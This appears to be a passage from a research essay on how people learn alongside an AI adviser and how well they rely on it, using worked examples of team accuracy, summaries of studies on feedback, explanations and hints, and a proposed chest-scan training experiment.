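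### A learner who stops too early

In an invented example, an AI is right on 80% of cases and a novice on 60%. Their mistakes are independent, so both are right on 48% of cases, only the novice on 12% and only the AI on 32%. If RSR and RAIR are both 0.6, the team's accuracy is 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.6, or 74.4%.

The novice then learns enough to be right on 70% of cases alone. The novice and the AI are both right on 56% of cases, only the novice is right on 14%, and only the AI is right on 24%. The team's accuracy then depends on how the novice treats the AI's advice.

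| What the novice does after learning | RSR | RAIR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the advice as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | 78.8% |
| Rejects more of the wrong advice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 81.6% |
| Rejects more of all the advice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 74.4% |
| Stops using the AI | 1 | 0 | 70.0% |

Someone who stops taking the AI's advice keeps every first answer, which is the same as an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0. The novice knows more than before but makes worse decisions than the team did before. The third row shows the break-even point. With RSR at 0.8, a RAIR below 0.30 cancels all the accuracy the team gained from the novice's learning.

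RAIR affects the team's accuracy more than RSR here because only the AI is right in 24% of cases, and only the novice is right in 14%. A one-point fall in RAIR therefore cancels a rise of about 1.7 points in RSR. When the AI's and the novice's mistakes are independent, this ratio equals the AI's odds of being right divided by the novice's, or (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (70 ÷ 30).

In general, giving up the AI lowers accuracy below its old level when the person's new accuracy alone is below the team's old accuracy. Even when it is above that level, the person can still be less accurate than if they had kept using the AI. Suppose the novice reaches 76% alone before giving up the AI. The clinic's records would show an improvement from the team's 74.4% to 76%, and nobody would see a problem. But with an RSR of 0.8 and a RAIR of 0.6, the team would now have reached 84.5%.

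To decide whether to go on using the AI, a person should compare working alone with working with it at their present level of skill. The advice raises accuracy if

P(only the AI right) × RAIR > P(only the person right) × (1 − RSR)

The person must accept more good corrections than bad ones. A learner who never gets outcome feedback cannot tell how many of each they have accepted.

### When stopping is the right choice

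For a person with an RSR of 0.8 and a RAIR of 0.6, advice from the same AI improves accuracy as long as they are right on fewer than about 92% of cases alone. A person can therefore benefit from an adviser less accurate than they are, provided they can recognise most of its mistakes. Someone who is equally likely to accept good and bad advice benefits only if their own accuracy is below the AI's 80%.

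The time it takes to consult the AI lowers these limits. Suppose consulting it takes a minute per case. Over 100 cases, a person who is right 70% of the time makes 11.6 more correct decisions by consulting the AI, or one for about every 9 minutes spent. A person who is right 84% of the time makes only 4.3 more, or one for about every 23 minutes. If another correct decision is worth 15 minutes of work, the first person should keep consulting the AI and the second should stop. Consulting can also take longer than a minute. In Wang's small trial, medical coders who saw the AI's highlights but still reviewed the whole chart took about six minutes longer per chart than coders without AI.

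Advice can also make a person less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of advice as the value of the AI's new evidence minus a penalty for using the advice badly. It concentrates on people who double-count evidence they share with the AI, as the radiologists did. If the AI has little new evidence, the penalty can be larger than the value of that evidence.

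In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find that weak advice makes a person less accurate if they already have more than half of the AI's evidence, ignore this overlap, and otherwise give the AI full weight. For example, such a person who is right 76% of the time and has 90% of the AI's evidence would lose accuracy by consulting an AI that is right less than about 74% of the time.

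The harm in this model is small: its formula limits the loss to about 1.5 percentage points unless the person gives the AI more than full weight. Real overlap may also be well below half. Using data from people answering exam questions with an AI, Kong and colleagues estimate the overlap at about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It is probably higher for a doctor and an AI that look at the same scan.

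Learning makes an AI's advice more redundant, because the person already has more of the evidence behind it. Kong and colleagues show that if the AI's evidence is a random selection from all the relevant evidence, a person can expect to have the same share of both. A novice who knows 40% of the relevant signs will already have about 40% of the AI's evidence, and an expert who knows 80% will have about 80%. This gives experts another good reason to put less weight on advice.

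### Learning the AI's mistakes

Learning from the AI can also harm the team while everyone keeps using it, because what the novice learns from it adds nothing to what the team knows. Suppose ten signs bear on a diagnosis. The AI uses five of them and the novice knows four, including two of the AI's, so together they have seven. The novice then learns two more. The team still has seven if these come from the AI, but nine if they come from a senior colleague and the AI doesn't use them.

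People can learn an AI's errors along with its knowledge, as the students diagnosing simulated tissue samples did. The next table again uses the invented novice with 70% accuracy and the AI with 80%. In the right-hand column, the novice now makes most of the AI's mistakes too.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 66% |
| Only the novice right | 14% | 4% |
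| Only the AI right | 24% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 16% |
| Best possible team | 94% | 84% |
| Team with RSR 0.8 and RAIR 0.6 | 81.6% | 77.6% |

The best possible team always sides with whichever partner is right. Its accuracy is the AI's 80% plus the share of cases that only the novice gets right, so the novice can add at most 14 points in the first column and 4 in the second. No real team would reach these limits, because people can't always tell which partner is right. Even the fully rational person in Guo and colleagues' framework would usually score lower.

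An ordinary unaided test would not reveal this harm, since the novice scores 70% in both columns. The tester would have to compare which cases the novice and the AI each get wrong. Some overlap in errors is normal even before anyone learns from an AI, because some cases are difficult for both the person and the AI. In Berger and colleagues' data, people alone were right on about 73% of the cases the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong.

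In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. They found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their choices more alike, and reduced "unique human knowledge", their term for what people know and an AI does not. In the simulation, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice preserved more of the benefit for both individuals and groups.

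Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2025), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, take the finding as a sign that people may try less hard once they have an AI. They add that AI advice benefits small groups but may harm larger ones. The invented example shows how this can happen. Without AI, novices who are each right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes, reach 65% by majority vote in a group of three and 85% in a group of 25. If they all consult the same AI, with RSR and RAIR at 0.6, each is right 74.4% of the time. Majority vote then reaches 80% in a group of three but only 81% in a group of 25, because most members are wrong when the AI is wrong.

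The calculation favours the large unaided group because it assumes that people's mistakes are independent, and real people's mistakes never fully are. The finding about choices made with advice does not show that people lost knowledge they could have used alone. The timing of AI advice may also matter, since it changed how many errors the lung-scan trainees shared.

A person's unique knowledge is valuable even when the AI is more accurate. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes research in which adding human judgments to teams of machines made them better at recognising objects, although the machines were better than the people on average. The method works only if people and machines make different mistakes and are more confident when they are more likely to be right. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports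 a similar benefit from combining diagnoses by doctors and AI models, in a study limited to written cases.

### Why the stronger partner matters

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The table shows the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference |
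|---|---|
| Team and person alone | +0.64 |
| Team and the better partner alone | −0.23 |
| – where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

On average, people working with the AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two partners would have done alone. This shortfall occurred where the AI was stronger than the person. People also gained most over working alone in these settings (+0.74), so those who give up the advice there could lose a lot of accuracy, even though they never used it fully.

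Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The formula supports this if the mistakes were independent, since people must then have settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly on the reviews and about 86% on the birds.

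Better judgment of advice is only one possible explanation, though. Suppose RSR is 0.8 and RAIR is 0.6, whether the person or the AI is more accurate. If the person is 60% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the team scores 76.8%, which is 3.2 points below the AI. If the person is 80% accurate and the AI is 60% accurate, the team scores 80.8%, which is 0.8 points above the person. People who generally favour their own answers will do better when those answers are usually right.

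The meta-analysis also compares different people doing different tasks, so it doesn't show that a novice who overtakes the AI will become better at judging its advice. The bird experiment gives some reason to expect that improvement. People who need the AI most don't necessarily use it most. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how readily they took advice.

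### What a stronger AI changes

Newer studies also find that some teams do worse than the AI alone. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 people who first answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two AI models, assigned at random. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and people working with it were right 85.1% of the time. The weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 78.7% alone and 79.5% with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models date from 2024, and today's best models are much stronger.

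People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a fully rational person would. They still followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements, because strong evidence can outweigh a person's doubts even at a quarter of its proper weight. Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because it didn't take into account the AI's reasoning, which people could read.

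In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, which covers generative AI, teams performed an average of 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner, compared with 0.23 in 2024. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the gap has grown. As in 2024, people gained more from working with the AI when it was the stronger partner.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not answered a lawsuit, met a list of requirements. The AI alone was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, but people working with the AI generally did better than either. They accepted most, but not all, of its correct recommendations.

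The formula shows that under-reliance reduces the team's accuracy more when the AI is stronger. In this table, the person is right 70% of the time, mistakes are independent, RSR stays at 0.8, and RAIR stays at 0.6.

| AI alone | Team | Points lost by stopping | Team compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.2% | 5.2 | +5.2 |
| 80% | 81.6% | 11.6 | +1.6 |
| 90% | 84.8% | 14.8 | −5.2 |
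| 99% | 87.7% | 17.7 | −11.3 |

As the AI improves, people lose more by giving it up, and they also waste more of its ability if they rely on it only as much as before. Even a perfect AI could raise this team's accuracy only to 88%, because the person would still reject four in ten of its corrections. The benefit of catching the AI's errors almost disappears as its errors become rarer. With an AI that is 99% accurate, a one-point fall in RAIR cancels out a rise of about 42 points in RSR.

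These losses would be smaller if people accepted more advice from a better AI, but in Kong and colleagues' data, people treated the two models' advice in much the same way. The models' different abilities explained about 93% of the difference in how much people gained.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI will eventually do better alone than with a person making the final decision. A fully rational person would never make the team worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that people who lower average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent a few very serious errors. The researchers also urge others in the field to report time, money and the consequences of different mistakes.

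A learner's progress may therefore make it less safe than expected to stop using the AI's advice. With an 80% accurate AI and the same RSR and RAIR as in the table, a novice who is right 60% of the time would lose 16.8 points of accuracy by stopping. If the novice learns enough to be right 70% of the time, the loss falls to 11.6 points. But if the AI improves to 90% over the same period, the loss is 14.8 points, so the AI's improvement cancels more than half of the reduction.

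## Design choices that affect both learning and reliance

The designers of an AI adviser decide whether it shows its reasoning, whether it gives answers or hints, and whether users find out who was right. These choices can affect both how much people learn and how well they use the advice, and a design that helps with one may harm the other.

### Models that people can read

Jiang and colleagues measured both learning from the AI and learning about it in an experiment where 288 people predicted house prices with help from a machine-learning model. Some models were transparent, so people could see the rule that turned a house's features into a price. Others were black boxes that showed only the price.

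Transparent models helped people learn from the AI and so make better predictions on their own later, especially when the rule was simple. Black-box models and more complex transparent ones were better for learning about the AI, because people who used them were less likely to discount advice they should have followed.

One likely reason is that people can memorise a simple rule and find specific faults in it, but can do neither with a black box. If a model adds $2,000 to its estimate of a house's price for every square metre and $15,000 for every bathroom, a person can do the same sum next time without it. They can also see that it leaves out the motorway behind the house, and may then trust it less than its track record warrants.

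People who initially predicted prices poorly did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, which helped somewhat with both kinds of learning. People who already predicted well did best with a black box, which reduced discounting of the AI's advice. This helped them most because they were more prone to discounting and had less to learn from the AI.

An invented example shows how ability can decide which design is better. Suppose the AI's typical error is $30,000, and people give its advice a weight of 0.4 if they can read the model and 0.6 if they can't. If their errors are independent of the AI's, then

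typical joint error = √[((1 − weight) × person's error)² + (weight × AI's error)²]

A weak predictor starts with a typical error of $100,000 and a strong one with $40,000. Only the transparent model teaches them anything.

| Typical error after using the model for a while | Transparent model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Weak predictor alone | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Weak predictor with the model | $38,000 | $44,000 |
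| Strong predictor alone | $38,000 | $40,000 |
| Strong predictor with the model | $26,000 | $24,000 |

The weak predictor learns so much from the transparent model that giving the model's advice too little weight hardly matters. The strong predictor learns little, so underweighting the advice makes the joint prediction worse. The strong predictor would still be slightly better off with the transparent model if the AI later became unavailable. An employer has to decide whether performance with the AI or without it matters more.

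Transparency does not always change how much weight people give to advice. In the house-price experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which studied reliance but not learning, people gave about the same weight to a clear model with two features as to a black box with eight. Transparency also made it harder for them to notice when the model had made a serious mistake.

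In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged tutors' responses with help from GPT-4. People accepted more of the AI's advice when it came with written reasons, whether the advice was right or wrong, but highlighted passages did not have this effect. Experienced tutors overrode correct advice more often than people who had never tutored, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that more able people discount advice too much.

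### Telling people the right answer

Outcome feedback could help with both kinds of learning, because the correct answer shows where the person went wrong and where the AI did. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026) updated their re-analysis of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. None of the ten studies that gave outcome feedback varied it. The table shows how teams compared with the better partner working alone, in standard deviations (g).

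| | Number of results | Team compared with the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All results with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people saw explanations, results were about 0.60 standard deviations better with feedback than without it (interval 0 to 0.94), but feedback made no clear difference when they saw none. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help a team only if feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is.

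That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A comparison between studies can show that feedback and good team results tend to occur together, but not that feedback caused the results, because researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, participants or AI systems. The association is still a good reason to test feedback.

Such differences could easily be large enough to matter. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams beat the stronger partner by 0.46 when that was the person and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Suppose feedback had no effect, but the person was the stronger partner in 80% of the results with feedback and 20% of those without it. The averages would then be +0.26 with feedback and −0.34 without it, a gap of 0.60.

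Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But the 24 results with both explanations and feedback came from only four studies, so almost any other feature those studies shared could explain them.

The re-analysis measured the team's performance, so it provides little evidence about learning. Only three of the ten studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. In three studies with data on every trial, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. This is learning about the AI, which need not involve new domain knowledge.

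An experiment outside this set did assign feedback at random. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. People made all their predictions alone, then revised them with an AI that was about 79% accurate. About half learned the true outcome after each revision, and some people in each group saw explanations.

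Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations, both in the first experiment and in a repeat with different participants. In the first experiment, accuracy improved by about half as much, and in the second the improvement was small and uncertain. Explanations did not reliably affect the weight of advice or accuracy. Feedback also worked no better with explanations than without them, although that combination had looked best in Berger and colleagues' comparison.

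Feedback also made people's use of the advice more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. This may be because a couple either wants a second date or doesn't, so an estimate of 70% looks either too cautious or wrong once people know the outcome. People also tended to go against the AI after following it had made a prediction worse, much as the hot stove effect would suggest. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance and accuracy with the AI but didn't test people without it afterwards, so we don't know whether feedback taught them anything about dating.

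### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

In some experiments, people learned from labelled examples or from explanations that left the choice to them. Buçinca and colleagues found that contrastive explanations raised people's later unaided scores. In one example, for a retired woman who wanted more muscle and more flexibility, their system contrasted the popular choice, resistance training, with the AI's choice, pilates, which does more for flexibility. They also measured reliance and perceived competence.

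People who saw these explanations were no better at resisting wrong advice than people who saw ordinary ones. Both groups gave the AI's answer in 58% of the cases where it was wrong. Each person saw only four such cases. The researchers also chose the AI's errors to be the ones laypeople were most likely to make, so some people would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. The study also measured reliance while people were still learning. A better test would offer them the AI again after the unaided test, when they had finished learning.

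Among people who had the AI, perceived competence was unrelated to learning. Those who saw ordinary explanations felt more competent than people who worked without AI, although they had not learned significantly more. Those who chose first and then saw why the AI's choice was better than their own learned significantly more than people without AI (43% on the final test against 32%), but felt about equally competent. If feeling competent makes people reject advice, ordinary explanations could lead them to reject it without making them much better at the task.

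### Hints, and answers only on request

Giving hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss of learning among the Turkish students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. But hints can give too little help and leave learners stuck, while too much help leads them to skip the thinking they would have learned from. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes this as the assistance dilemma, a term from research on tutoring.

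In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle part of the experiment, some people could give up either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for a hint that showed where one randomly chosen object belonged. Everyone worked alone before and after.

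| | No hints | Expensive hints | Cheap hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct placements per minute, working alone | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

The gains are in the order we would expect if hints replaced practice, but the evidence is weak. Even the difference between cheap hints and no hints was significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided p < 0.10). Accuracy in the final part was about the same in all three groups, and people given cheap hints earlier were mainly slower.

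In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests no longer predicted improvement once the researchers controlled for this time and for initial ability. This may be a reason to tell people to try first, but those who found the puzzles easier to learn may have needed help later. The experiment measured learning and how often people asked for help, but it did not test whether learning helps people reject bad advice, because every hint was correct.

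A milder option is to offer guidance by default and give full answers only to people who ask for them. Maier and colleagues did this in their fractions experiment and found no significant loss of unaided performance (62% on the final test, against 65% for people who had practised without AI). They also tested two ways to discourage people from asking for answers:

- **Messages about their own AI use.** After each problem, these told people how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. People who got the messages asked for fewer full answers and scored about 5 percentage points higher on the final test than other AI users. This is a third of a problem out of six, and the result is borderline (one-sided p = 0.03).
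- **Points for using less help.** These made people use the assistant less in general, but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or raise test scores.

The messages did not make people better at predicting their own scores, so they seem to have changed people's behavior without correcting their beliefs about their ability. Maier and colleagues measured learning, perceived competence and requests for help, but not whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

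### Periods without the AI

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work to preserve skills. This advice is untested, but following it may only slightly reduce accuracy. The invented novice is right on 70% of cases alone and 81.6% with the AI, so doing every tenth case alone would lower the novice's overall accuracy by about 1.2 points. If RSR and RAIR stayed the same, the novice would only have to improve from 70% to a little over 72% alone to make up the loss. A hospital could avoid even this loss by using old scans with confirmed diagnoses for the unassisted practice, which would also allow immediate feedback.

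Unaided practice could increase or decrease reliance on AI. It shows people what they can do without help, which should correct false confidence. But it also makes them more practised at working alone, which could lead them into a competency trap.

Designers can also adjust help to what a person is ready to learn. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested this with 60 learners who practised parallel parking or racing in a driving simulator. With this help, learners' unassisted driving improved up to seven times as much as with standard shared control, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. The sevenfold figure may exaggerate the benefit, since even a small gain produces a large ratio when the comparison group hardly improves. The studies measured learning but not reliance on advice, because the system shared the driving instead of making recommendations.

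### Showing people their own accuracy beside the AI's

Knowing how accurate the AI is doesn't seem to be enough for people to make good use of its advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of questions right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, even though the researchers had told them it was right about 76% of the time. Explanations did not improve their accuracy. The study was small, with about 27 people judging by its published statistics, and did not test learning.

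People also need to know how accurate they are themselves. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) asked 94 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to under-rely on the AI more (a correlation of 0.40) and also to over-rely on it more (0.34). Ability may explain part of this. The study measured under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations after which the person's final answer was wrong, and people who know less start with more wrong answers. The researchers then designed ways to make people judge their confidence more carefully, such as asking why their answer might be wrong or letting them bet on it. These methods target perceived competence and reliance, not learning.

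He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested a tutorial meant to reduce overconfidence. It gave people some evidence about both their own performance and the AI's, but had no clear effect overall. A running tally of how often the person and the AI were each right would give more direct evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), whose participants received no feedback, suggests that future experiments compare feedback on the correct answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation.

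### When the AI learns too

Some AI systems also learn from the people who use them. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Learn From Each Other*, ran three online experiments on recognising emotions. The people and the AI were about equally accurate, and neither was very good at the task. They found that people and the AI could learn from each other. But the AI's feedback and the way the two worked together affected people's learning and the AI's learning unequally, and could be harmful. The effects also depended on how inclined people were to reflect before answering.

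Lu and colleagues studied how both people and the AI learn, not whether people used advice well. Their results suggest that the best design for collecting people's corrections may not be the best for teaching people. An AI that keeps learning also makes it riskier to stop using it, because people who gave up on an early version won't notice that it has improved.

### An experiment on feedback, learning and switching the AI off

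One experiment could combine what these studies measured separately. Novices would read old chest scans with confirmed diagnoses once a week for eight weeks. The AI would be right about 80% of the time, and the experimenters would pick the scans at random, without adding AI errors. They would randomly assign the novices to five groups.

| AI available | What people see after each practice scan |
|---|---|
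| No | Nothing |
| No | The correct diagnosis |
| Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | The correct diagnosis |
| Yes | The correct diagnosis and a running tally of how often they and the AI have been right, even while the AI is off |

Each session has the same steps:

1. People predict how many of ten new scans they would get right alone, and how many the AI would.
2. They read those ten scans alone and don't hear the answers.
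3. They practise on 30 more, giving a first answer to each. If they have the AI and it is switched on, they then see its advice and give a final answer.
4. They can switch the AI on or off at any time. Its advice takes ten seconds to appear, so switching it off saves time, but their pay depends on correct final answers.
5. On six of the 30 practice scans, chosen at random, people in the AI groups see the advice even if they have switched it off.

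The change in unaided scores measures actual learning, and the change in people's predictions of their own scores measures perceived learning. The six compulsory scans show how people would use the advice if they still had it. Over eight weeks, someone who is right 70% of the time alone would see about 12 compulsory scans on which only the AI was right and about 7 on which only they were right. That is enough to estimate RAIR and RSR for a group, and to tell whether the people who switched the AI off were losing accuracy.

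Comparing the last two groups would test part of the hot stove effect. After switching the AI off, people with the tally can still see how often it would have been right, while people who only hear the diagnosis can't. If missing evidence keeps people away from the AI, more people with the tally should switch it back on.

In week four, the experimenters also vary how competent people feel. In the unaided test, they give half of each group ten easy scans and the other half ten hard ones, then tell everyone their score. People who got the easy scans should rate themselves more highly, although they know no more than the others. If they then switch the AI off more often and reject more of its correct advice on the compulsory scans, false confidence is the likely cause. The scores are real, but the analysis of learning should leave out that week's test.

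In week eight, the people who have had no AI get it for the first time. This lets the experimenters separate effects that Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define for people who use an algorithm repeatedly, in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated use. Suppose people who have never had the AI score 70% alone and 79% when they first get it, while people who have had it for eight weeks score 73% alone and 83% with it.

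| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: getting the AI for the first time | 79 − 70 | +9 points |
| Habituation: having had it before | 83 − 79 | +4 points |
| Global: having it throughout or not at all | 83 − 70 | +13 points |
| Skilling: working alone after having had it | 73 − 70 | +3 points |

A negative skilling effect would mean that people with the AI learned less than people who practised without it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend going further and starting and stopping the AI at times chosen randomly for each person. Because people can switch the AI off, these would all be effects of having access to it, which may be much smaller than the effects of using it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, for example, 33 of the 82 people who could buy hints never did.

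The final unaided test should be longer than the weekly ones, with perhaps 40 scans. At that length, if people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, the experiment would need about 115 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two groups. With only eight scans, as in the bird experiment's tests, it would need about 320 per group. A month later, everyone would take another unaided test to see who still knew the subject. They would then read a last set of scans with the AI switched off but available, to see who chose to switch it on.
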